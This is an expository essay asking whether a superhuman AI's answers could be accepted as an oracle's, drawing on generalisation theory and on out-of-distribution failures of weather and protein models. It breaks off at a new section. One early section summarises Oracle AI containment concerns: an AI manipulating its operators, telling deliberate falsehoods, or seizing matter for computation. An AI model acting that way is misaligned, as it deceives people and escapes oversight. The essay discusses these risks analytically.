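# Whether a superhuman AI could be treated as an oracle

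## What it would mean to treat an AI as an oracle

An oracle, in the ordinary sense, is a source whose answers people accept because that source gave them. The Greeks consulted oracles at shrines such as Delphi. Alan Turing borrowed the word for mathematics in the 1930s, and AI safety researchers later used it for a proposed machine that would only answer questions. The question here is whether people could treat an AI far more able than any of them as an oracle in the ordinary sense, taking its answers as correct simply because it produced them.

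Some AI systems already produce work that few people could have produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The paper also discusses artificial superintelligence, informally a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people, and cautions that even such a system would not be omnipotent. This caution is about feats such as curing ageing, but it also applies to answering questions. A system is *superhuman* at a task when it beats the best people at that task by some stated measure, but it can still lose to them on particular instances.

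### Three uses of the word

At Delphi a priestess, the Pythia, spoke for the god Apollo. In Plato's *Apology* (Fowler's translation of 1914), Socrates tells an Athenian court that his friend Chaerephon once asked there whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the Pythia replied that no one was. This baffled Socrates, who thought himself not wise at all. Yet he ruled out a lie by the god, "for that is not possible for him", and wondered what the god meant. He did look for a wiser man, hoping to refute the oracle, but found none. Apollo has authority in this story because he is a god, and nobody mentions how often the oracle had been right before.

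Turing's oracle is a piece of mathematics. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing supposes that we have some means of solving every problem in a certain class, which he calls number-theoretic. The class includes Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both unsolved when he wrote. He declines to describe this "kind of oracle" any further, except to add that it cannot be a machine. He then builds the oracle into a new sort of device, the o-machine. An o-machine follows a fixed table of rules, as any computer does, until it enters one special state. From there it moves into one of two further states, depending on whether a particular statement about the formula it has marked is true. (The statement is that the formula yields 2 for every positive integer; Turing shows that every number-theoretic theorem can take this form.)

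The oracle in this construction cannot err, because Turing made the machine's next state depend directly on the true answer. The biographical article *Alan Turing* treats the device as a tool for studying relative computability, meaning what a machine could compute if it were given the answers to some other set of questions. The machine still has limits, since Turing proves that no o-machine can determine, for every o-machine, whether it will go on printing 0s and 1s forever.

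The term "Oracle AI" implies much less than "oracle" usually does. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition restricts the AI's output to answers but doesn't require them to be correct, so a machine that always answered wrongly would still qualify.

### The Oracle AI proposal

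*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom start from the worry that machines could probably surpass human intelligence, and that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to goals its makers got wrong. Because getting the goals right had proved harder than people expected, they ask whether restricting what the system can do would help, and they review methods for keeping it restricted.

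Most of the article concerns motives and containment. According to LessWrong, it covers physical security ("boxing"), the difficulty of programming an AI to answer questions and do nothing else, and the psychological weaknesses a clever machine could exploit in its operators. It also reviews possible methods for measuring an Oracle's accuracy. This review matters most here because it treats accuracy as something to establish by measurement, as with a thermometer, since nothing in the design makes an Oracle accurate. The article concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

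LessWrong summarises a more basic objection from *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Only a few of the things a machine could believe are correct, so some process must select them, and that process in effect pursues the goal of correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal. An oracle might therefore turn the matter outside its box, including people, into computing hardware to make a hard question easier to answer. The argument is informal, and it seems weakest in moving from "a process selects correct beliefs" to "the process makes plans to get better at selecting them".

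Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, separated systems that have their own goals from systems that only compute an output. Within the second group, he distinguished advisors, which work out what people ought to do, from question-answerers and from predictors, which use existing data to give probabilities for future data. He made these distinctions with safety in mind, but they also matter for judging accuracy. Anyone can check a weather predictor's forecast the next day, but it is much less clear what would show that an advisor had been wrong about what a country ought to do.

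*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar system, which Bengio and colleagues call "Scientist AI" and would explicitly train to have no goals in the world. They note that an AI which only answers queries is an old idea, and concede that it can still be viewed as an agent, since its answers affect what people do (a prediction can even change the event it predicts). As in 2012, the main concern is what a question-answering machine might cause to happen. Whether its answers would be true is a separate question, which confining the machine perfectly would not settle.

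### The argument from superiority

The case for giving a superhuman AI the standing of Delphi is short enough to number:

1. The system outperforms every human at tasks of this kind.
2. The system answers *p* to this question.
3. So people should accept *p*.

It is an attractive argument, partly because people reason this way about good doctors and usually come to no harm. But the conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 summarises results on some collection of tasks, and the conclusion concerns one question that may not resemble any of them. To connect the two, the argument needs something like this:

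- The superiority that people measured covers this question.

The words "of this kind" in premise 1 make the gap easy to miss. Suppose an imaginary program that names birds from photographs gets 970 pictures right on a test of 1,000, while the best ornithologist gets 940. Premise 1 is true of this program, but it still got 30 pictures wrong, and the ornithologist may have got many of those 30 right. A person who always sides with the program will do better over the whole test than one who always sides with the ornithologist, but will also end up with 30 false beliefs. The test result may have very little bearing on a photograph taken tomorrow, in fog, on another continent.

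Another problem is that a system can outperform people and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that on some class of very hard questions the best people are right one time in ten and the machine is right three times in ten. The machine is three times as accurate as the best people, but any given answer from it is probably false. Its record might justify preferring its answer to a human's, but it would not justify believing that answer. The missing premise must therefore be that, on this question, the system is both better than people and right often enough for the purpose at hand.

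Croesus, king of Lydia, faced this problem in the sixth century BC. Herodotus writes in the *Histories* (Godley's translation of 1920) that Croesus wanted advice about attacking Persia and decided to test the oracles first. He sent messengers to several shrines to ask, on the hundredth day after they left his capital, what he was doing at that moment, and to write down the answers. The Pythia at Delphi correctly described a tortoise and lamb's flesh boiling in bronze, and Croesus concluded that Delphi was the only true place of divination.

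The test was a fairly good one because Croesus had picked a *checkable question*, one whose answer somebody can test without trusting whoever gave it. His next question was about attacking the Persians, and he could check that answer only by fighting the war. Herodotus reports that two oracles both told him that if he sent an army against the Persians, he would destroy a great empire. Delighted, he attacked, and he lost his own empire. Herodotus writes that when Croesus complained, the priestess answered that he should have asked whose empire the god meant.

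The oracle's answer in this story was true, but Croesus misread it. Misreading is another way that accepting an answer can go wrong, even when the source is perfect. But Croesus trusted the oracle because he made the inference in the numbered argument. He had tested how well Delphi could report a distant event in the present, and he assumed the result also applied to its advice about the future.

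In Plato's account, Socrates questioned the craftsmen of Athens and found that they knew things he did not. But each craftsman also thought himself wise in the most important other matters, because he practised his own art well. A user who assumes that an AI's record in mathematics carries over to foreign policy overrates the AI in the same way that the craftsmen overrated themselves.

### What a test score leaves out

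Several terms help to say exactly where the missing premise can fail. The bird program will serve for all of them.

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average, usually measured on a set of test tasks, such as correctly naming 970 out of 1,000 birds. *Reliability* is how dependably the system is right across repeats, rewordings and changed conditions. For example, a reliable program that recognizes a heron in a picture will recognize it again the next day, and when the picture is a little darker.

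In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear reactors to argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be very reliable within the range of work it suits. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on one set of general research-assistant tasks and another of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, as they admit, and other researchers might reasonably define the measures differently. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that enough capability brings reliability with it.

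The *training distribution* is the range of inputs that a system's makers trained it on, and how often each kind appeared. For a system that identifies birds, it might be pictures of garden birds in daylight, with tens of thousands of robins and hardly any bitterns. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it was absent from that range or very rare in it, as a penguin or a bittern would be here. If the test pictures come from the same gardens as the training pictures, a score of 970 doesn't measure how well the system identifies penguins.

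*Average-case* performance is performance over typical inputs, and *worst-case* performance is performance on the inputs where the system does worst. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 test pictures show young gulls, and the program gets 20 of those wrong. Its average is still 97 per cent, but it is right about young gulls only one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues kept their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide such failures. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would look fine on average.

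*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If the program is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the birds it names with 80 per cent confidence are what it says. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a weaker program gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent, a gap of 15 points. It gives another 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, so there is no gap. The weighted average gap is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points, and the score is 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

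A good calibration score can mislead too. If the original program attached a confidence of 97 per cent to every one of its 1,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on that test, but its user could not tell which 30 answers were wrong. That takes a separate ability, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A system with that ability can make good use of *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". People also measure calibration, like accuracy, on a particular set of inputs, and it may not hold on others. The program could misname a whole colony of penguins and still attach 97 per cent confidence to every answer.

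### Honest error and deliberate falsehood

A machine can give a false answer in two ways. In an *honest error*, the false answer is the best one the system could find. For example, the bird program calls a penguin a razorbill because it has never encountered one. In a *deliberate falsehood*, the system has worked out the right answer but gives a different one because doing so serves some goal. Much of the worry about an Oracle AI's motives is that it might tell deliberate falsehoods or steer people with true answers.

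Deliberate falsehood and the penguin case need different remedies. Better motives, if anyone knew how to instil them, would address the first but not the second. Reliability doesn't guarantee good motives either. Rabanser and colleagues, who did not measure value alignment, warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's.

Honest error is the main concern from here on. It is the harder case for anyone who hopes to use a superhuman AI as an oracle, because it would remain even after a complete solution to the problem that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set themselves. An Oracle AI whose only goal was to answer truthfully, and which could not persuade anyone to let it out of its box, could still be wrong about *p*.

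## Why success on training questions leaves other answers undetermined

The argument from superiority depends on the premise that a machine's measured superiority extends to the question someone is asking. Computer scientists have a theory of *generalisation*, which describes when good results on one set of questions carry over to others. It gives a firm guarantee for new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The guarantee weakens as new questions differ more from the training questions, and for some questions there is no guarantee.

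### What the usual guarantee covers

Training selects a rule from a large set of possible rules, where a rule is anything that assigns an answer to every input. In a neural network, each setting of the internal numbers gives one rule. The developers collect a sample of questions with known answers, and an optimisation procedure searches for a rule with a low average error on that sample. They then usually test the rule on questions from the same collection that they kept out of training.

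A rule could do well on the sample by luck. The guarantee limits how much luck can contribute, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a simple version of it:

error on new questions ≤ error on the sample + √((ln 1/P + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of questions in the sample, *P* is the weight the developers gave the rule before seeing the data, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are a million rules with equal weight, a sample of 100,000 questions, and a 1 per cent chance of failure. The square root is then just under 0.01, so a rule that is wrong on 2 per cent of the sample will be wrong on at most about 3 per cent of new questions, unless the developers drew a very unlucky sample. For any single rule, a sample this large is extremely unlikely to understate its error rate by a full percentage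 point, and the total chance of this happening is still small when added up over a million rules.

This guarantee assumes that the new questions come from the same distribution as the sample, and it covers only average performance. It is therefore a poor fit for the questions people would most like to ask an oracle. A sample of questions with known answers can't include a question whose answer nobody knew, and the questions people have answered may differ systematically from those they haven't.

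### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose that people ask the system the same types of question as in training, with the same right answers, but in different proportions. A short calculation still limits the damage. Say the error rate in training was 0.1 per cent, and no type of question becomes more than 50 times as common. Each type contributes its frequency, multiplied by the error rate on that type, to the overall error. If no frequency grows more than fiftyfold, neither does the total:

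error in use ≤ 50 × 0.1% = 5%

The error reaches 5 per cent only if all the mistakes fall on the types whose share grows most. If bitterns make up one in 1,000 of the bird program's training pictures, and the program gets every bittern wrong and every other bird right, its error rate is 0.1 per cent. When a warden takes it to a reed bed where one picture in 20 shows a bittern, its error rate rises to 5 per cent. If the program had failed only on puffins, the warden might never have noticed, because puffins are seabirds and don't live in reed beds.

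This bound quickly stops being informative. If some type becomes 1,000 times as common, the limit is 1,000 × 0.1 per cent, or 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. If a type had zero probability in training, there is no bound, because no multiple of zero gives its new frequency. The rule's mistakes on that type added nothing to its training error, so it could get all of those questions right or all of them wrong and have the same training error.

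Developers who expect a shift can try to correct for it by *importance weighting*, which multiplies the error on each training example by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. This makes the weighted training data resemble the data in use. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that this ratio is typically unknown and has to be estimated, and that the correction can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri describe simple cases where the technique fails in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. Even perfect weights would not help with types of questions that never came up in training, because there are no examples to weight.

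### Two rules for leap years

A small example shows why the training record can be perfect and still leave an answer open. Suppose somebody trains a program to recognise leap years, using every year from 1901 to 2099. Here are two rules it might end up with:

- A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4.
- A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

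The second is the Gregorian calendar's rule. The two rules give the same answer for all 199 training years, because the only training year divisible by 100 is 2000, which is also divisible by 400. They first differ for 2100, which is a leap year under the first rule and an ordinary year under the second.

A perfect score on the training years is no evidence about which rule the program has learned. Holding back 50 of those years for a test doesn't help, since both rules are right about them too, and neither does showing the program the same years a million times. A year from outside the range would help, as would some knowledge of calendars from elsewhere.

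D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The rule it returns may then depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers it started from.

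One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass the disease on, and the average number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 1.2 with *D* = 1, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and got two forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of *D* from which they started the search. They had generated the data from the same model they were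 fitting, so the disagreement did not come from using the wrong model.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data favour a bad rule. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A program trained on photographs of these lesions came to rely heavily on the ink, which did predict cancer in those photographs. Every well-trained copy of that program should share the fault. In the leap-year example, nothing in the data favours the bad rule, so one copy may be right about 2100 and another wrong.

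D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. The models did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from outside it. A model's accuracy on the first group poorly predicted its accuracy on the second (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). These models are small and simple by current standards, but a larger model can learn a wider range of rules, so size alone does not remove the problem.

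### A bound for a change of domain

The reweighting bound breaks down for questions that never came up in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found one that can still say something about them. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email (the source) and then sorts the email of a new user (the target). In its short form the bound is:

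target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ

*Source error* is how often the trained rule is wrong about the first group's email.

The *divergence* measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules can differ between the source and target emails. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of rules that the training procedure could have returned.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single rule can achieve. If the new user wants to read the advertisements that everyone else calls spam, no rule works well for both, so λ is large, and we should not expect training on the first group's email to produce a good filter for the new user.

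The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule. The trained rule can be wrong about a target email only if the joint rule is also wrong or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The trained rule's target error is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and λ, which is the joint rule's source error plus its target error. If the source error is 1 per cent, half the divergence is 10 per cent and λ is 3 per cent, the target error is at most 14 per cent.

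In the leap-year example, the bound is uninformative. If the target is the years 2100, 2200 and 2300, source error is zero, and so is λ, because the Gregorian rule is right everywhere. But the two rules always agree on the source and always disagree on the target, so half the divergence is 100 per cent, and so is the bound. The bound cannot be any lower, because the program could have either rule, and one of them is wrong about all three years.

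Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from samples of questions alone, which developers can often collect long before they can collect correct answers. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers to the target questions. The new email user can supply some of those answers by marking a few messages as spam. When nobody can answer the target questions, nobody can measure λ, and anyone who relies on the bound has to assume that λ is small.

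### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

None of this prevents a system from being superhuman. Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people, and a perfect imitator of people would presumably make their mistakes. But *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) sets out five ways an imitator can do better than the people it imitates.

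The first is that averaging reduces noise. Suppose three people estimate a distance that is really 100 miles, and they answer 90, 105 and 114. Their errors are 10, 5 and 14 miles. A program that learns to give the average answer says 103, an error of 3 miles. It is more accurate than any of the three, though everything it learned about the distance came from them.

The second is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a program that predicts the typical answer to each question will answer like a hydrologist about water and like an entomologist about insects. No single person is an expert in both. Cunningham notes that, for the same reason, the program will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. If everyone wrote about everything, the program would blend the hydrologist's views on insects with the entomologist's, and it would do worse than each of them in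 their own field.

Both mechanisms can make a system superhuman on questions like those that people have answered well, but neither helps with questions that people have not. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps errors that everyone shares. If a thousand clerks all believe that every fourth year is a leap year, a program that averages their answers will correct occasional mistakes about 1996 but will still wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

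An imitator can still gain on new questions through interpolation, Cunningham's third mechanism. He gives an algebraic example, which also works with parcels. A courier charges a base price, adds an amount for express delivery or subtracts it for slow delivery, and adds a second amount for a heavy parcel or subtracts it for a light one. Anna has sent only heavy parcels, and paid 8 for express and 4 for slow. Ben has sent only express parcels, and paid 8 for a heavy one and 6 for a light one. Neither of them alone can work out the price of a slow, light parcel, but a program that learns from both sets of receipts can. Slow delivery saves 4 and a light parcel saves 2, so the price is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

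The program correctly answers a question that neither Anna nor Ben could, about a combination in neither set of receipts. But it is right only because the courier's discounts add together. If the courier also had a minimum charge of 3, all the receipts would look the same and the program's answer would be wrong. The program does better than Anna and Ben on the new question by combining the data with an assumption about how prices work, which the receipts do not test.

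Cunningham's fourth mechanism is that a computer may start with better assumptions, or priors, than people do. In his hypothetical example, a program trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, but its answer could depend on the form of the request. If asked where Venus will be on a given date, the program would imitate an astronomer and use the astronomers' theory, but if given the opening words of an observation record to complete, it might use the better pattern. So asking an imitator questions, as one would an oracle, may be the wrong way to get at what it has learned.

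The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good summary without being able to write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the human writers may have had a different aim.

He also separates several meanings of "superhuman". A system's average error might be smaller than the typical person's, smaller than the best person's, or no larger than the average error of the closest human answer to each question. A system can easily meet the first two standards by removing noise and pooling expertise, but meeting the third would take interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge.

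A program that learns a game by playing against itself, rather than by imitating people, is trained directly on whether it wins, so its skill is not limited by human skill. Its developers still need some assumption to generalize from the positions in its training to other positions.

### No free lunch in a structured world

Learning theorists call such assumptions an *inductive bias*. No learning method has a bias that suits every situation, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) proves, loosely speaking, that for any two learning methods, the number of possible truths on which the first makes fewer errors outside its training set equals the number on which the second does. This holds even when one method picks the candidate that did best on held-back data and the other picks the worst.

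*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem with oatmeal. Oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Somebody has tried six of them and disliked them all. The person might like both of the remaining kinds, neither, only the first, or only the second. Whatever a learning method predicts about these two, it is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one, so every method has an average error of one half.

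Critics have attacked the theorem for counting all four cases equally in its average. Treating every way of completing the data as equally likely assumes that nobody can learn anything, because after any number of nasty bowls the next is still as likely to be nice as nasty. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving things, and he did not claim that all cases are equally likely in the real world. He writes that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need equal weighting: any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

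The theorem shows that, without some assumption about the world, nothing guarantees that machine learning will succeed on new questions. It does not show that machine learning must fail on them, and anyone who cites it as proof that a superhuman AI is impossible has misread it.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a suitable assumption exists and is already built into neural networks. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible data are patternless. Of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more, whereas real datasets can usually be shortened a great deal. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, and the language models the team tested had this bias even before any training. The team also applied networks designed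 for photographs to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, and could still prove that the networks would do well on new rows from the same tables. If very different fields share this kind of structure, that would help explain why one kind of model can succeed in so many of them.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a mathematical version of the same reply, which is that some methods do better than others on average if simpler truths are more probable. Wolpert objects that work of this sort assumes a particular distribution of problems and then derives the advantage from it. His objection is correct, but it is a weak reason to give up an assumption that has worked so widely.

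A more serious difficulty is that the simplest rule that fits isn't always correct. The simpler of the two leap-year rules, for example, is wrong about 2100. Goldblum and colleagues' result about new rows from the same table concerns the no-free-lunch problem, which they distinguish from failure on out-of-distribution inputs.

Breadth of training helps more here. A program that had also seen the calendars for 1700, 1800 and 1900 would have evidence against the simpler rule, and one that had read an encyclopedia would probably have read a statement of the exception. This is the best reason to expect a system trained on a large part of the world's writing to do well on questions that look new. Many of these questions are less new than they look, and others may be answerable using a pattern that holds in several fields. But the theory doesn't establish how far such patterns extend, or whether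 a given system has learned the right one. Finding out requires testing the system on questions that differ from the training questions in known ways and whose answers come from an independent source.

Ordinary test scores are only partial evidence that a system will answer other questions correctly. Jo and Wilson (2026) observe in *Position* that nearly all current evaluations of AI treat capability as average performance over the questions the test's makers chose. Many tests also use human answers as the key, as Cunningham points out. A system taking such a test loses a mark for being right where the people were wrong and gains one for making the same mistake they did.

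## What happens when systems meet conditions absent from their training

Weather forecasting is a good place to test a system on questions that differ from its training in a known way, because anyone can check the forecasts against the weather that followed. The best AI models, which learn from decades of past weather, forecast global weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the best numerical models, which calculate it from the laws of physics. The AI models also run at least 10,000 times faster.

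### A forecaster that never saw a strong storm

A *gray swan* is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record. An AI model might still forecast one correctly if it has learned from weak storms how wind, pressure and heat affect each other, because those relationships might also hold in a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They deleted the strong storms from a model's training data so that such storms would be unprecedented for that model.

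They used FourCastNet, which takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses its own prediction as the next starting point. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They then trained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015:

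- the complete record;
- the record without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale;
- an equally short record that kept all the strong storms and lost other moments at random;
- the record without strong storms in the western Pacific;
- the record without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

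Sun and colleagues trained five models on each version, each starting from different random numbers, for a total of 25. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day in 2023. The models with strong storms in their training data predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models without strong storms all predicted that Lee would first weaken and then strengthen very slowly, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

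The results for the other storms were much the same. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms showed some skill until the real pressure approached that value. After that, their predicted storms strengthened much more slowly, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

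An error of 10 hPa or more is the difference here between a moderate Category 3 storm and a devastating Category 5. Sun and colleagues call this a false negative and regard it as the worst type of error when people have to act on a forecast. Nothing in the output signalled a problem, and anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled, because five separately trained copies of the model, each run from 51 different starting states, all predicted that Lee would weaken.

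The models that lost a random quarter of the record did about as well as those that kept all of it, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The models trained without strong storms also matched the others closely on the usual scores, which covered global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and storm paths. A forecasting office that compared only these scores would have had no reason to prefer one model to another. As with the two leap-year rules, only a test on the missing cases could distinguish the models.

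### Storms from another ocean

The models whose training lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the models trained on the complete record. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly contain a storm's location, so the model could have learned a separate pattern for each ocean.

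Storms outside the tropics did not help in this way. The record without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms in the middle latitudes. But those storms get their energy from a different process, and their winds are often weak even when the pressure is low. In the tropics, wind speed rises much more consistently as pressure falls. So the model had trained on the right pressures, but not on the process that produces them in a tropical cyclone. The training data seem to help only if they contain a storm that works in the same way and is about as strong, wherever it happened.

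Even the models trained on the complete record had not learned all the relevant physics. Within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre, the winds and pressures in their forecasts violated a balance of forces that holds in the training data. The models trained without strong storms violated it about as badly. The models trained on the complete record therefore made better forecasts because their training data included storms of comparable strength, and apparently not because they followed this physical law more closely.

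FourCastNet is an early model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train, and cyclones are only one kind of extreme weather. They expect newer models that learn in the same way to share the weakness, but they did not test any. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast, and the relative improvement was larger near cyclones than globally. But these models' training data still included strong storms, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a storm stronger than any on record. The paper also cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

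A good model can fail on rare events even when nobody has tampered with its training. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassesses Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than numerical models overall, but it did poorly on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

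### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Another way to create unfamiliar conditions is to change the question so that the right answer changes too. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with proteins in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Many drugs work by settling into a pocket on a protein, where attractions between the atoms hold them in place. *Co-folding models* predict the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. One of them, AlphaFold3, placed about 81 per cent of molecules within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of their true position on a standard test, compared with 38 per cent for the previous best method.

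Masters and colleagues ran AlphaFold3 and three similar models on altered versions of CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions, each with changes to the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and so removed most of what held the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

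With glycine in the pocket, all four models still put ATP in its original position. With phenylalanine, some models shifted ATP, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, which should have had no room for it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. With the dissimilar amino acids, the models again left ATP in its original position.

The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test with a combination absent from that data, the protein MEK1 and a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models placed the molecule correctly in the unaltered protein and hardly moved it after any of the three changes. The team also ran AlphaFold3 on 285 other combinations of protein and molecule. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it put the molecule in the correct place in 78 per cent of the unaltered proteins. After the alterations, it still put it there in 42 to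 52 per cent.

To check that the altered proteins should not bind ATP, Masters and colleagues simulated the forces between the atoms. In the simulations, ATP was in the unaltered CDK2 pocket 61 per cent of the time, in the glycine version 42 per cent of the time, and never in the other two versions. The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears, since ATP might well have stayed where they put it. The other two results are much stronger evidence, although a simulation is not a laboratory measurement.

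Some of the models did react to changes in the small molecule. In another test, the team added chemical groups one at a time to a sugar, which should have gradually stopped it from binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar out too early, after the first addition, when it was still bound 81 per cent of the time in the simulation. Boltz-1 left it near its original place even after the fifth, when it was never bound in the simulation.

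The likely cause is that most of these models use the protein's sequence along with data from a search for related proteins and known structures. Changing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results the same, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP.

To be fair, such proteins are highly artificial, and a co-folding model always has to put the molecule somewhere, so it can indicate that nothing binds only by reporting low confidence. But the share of molecules that stayed in place was largely independent of AlphaFold3's confidence, so a user could not have relied on that signal. Structure predictors can still be useful for new work. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier projects that used AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3's predecessor, to search for new binding molecules. The predicted structures led to molecules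 similar in number and quality to those found with experimental structures.

### Puzzles that nobody has explained to the model

The best evidence of success comes from general language models that developers have also trained on reasoning tasks. These models work through many steps before answering.

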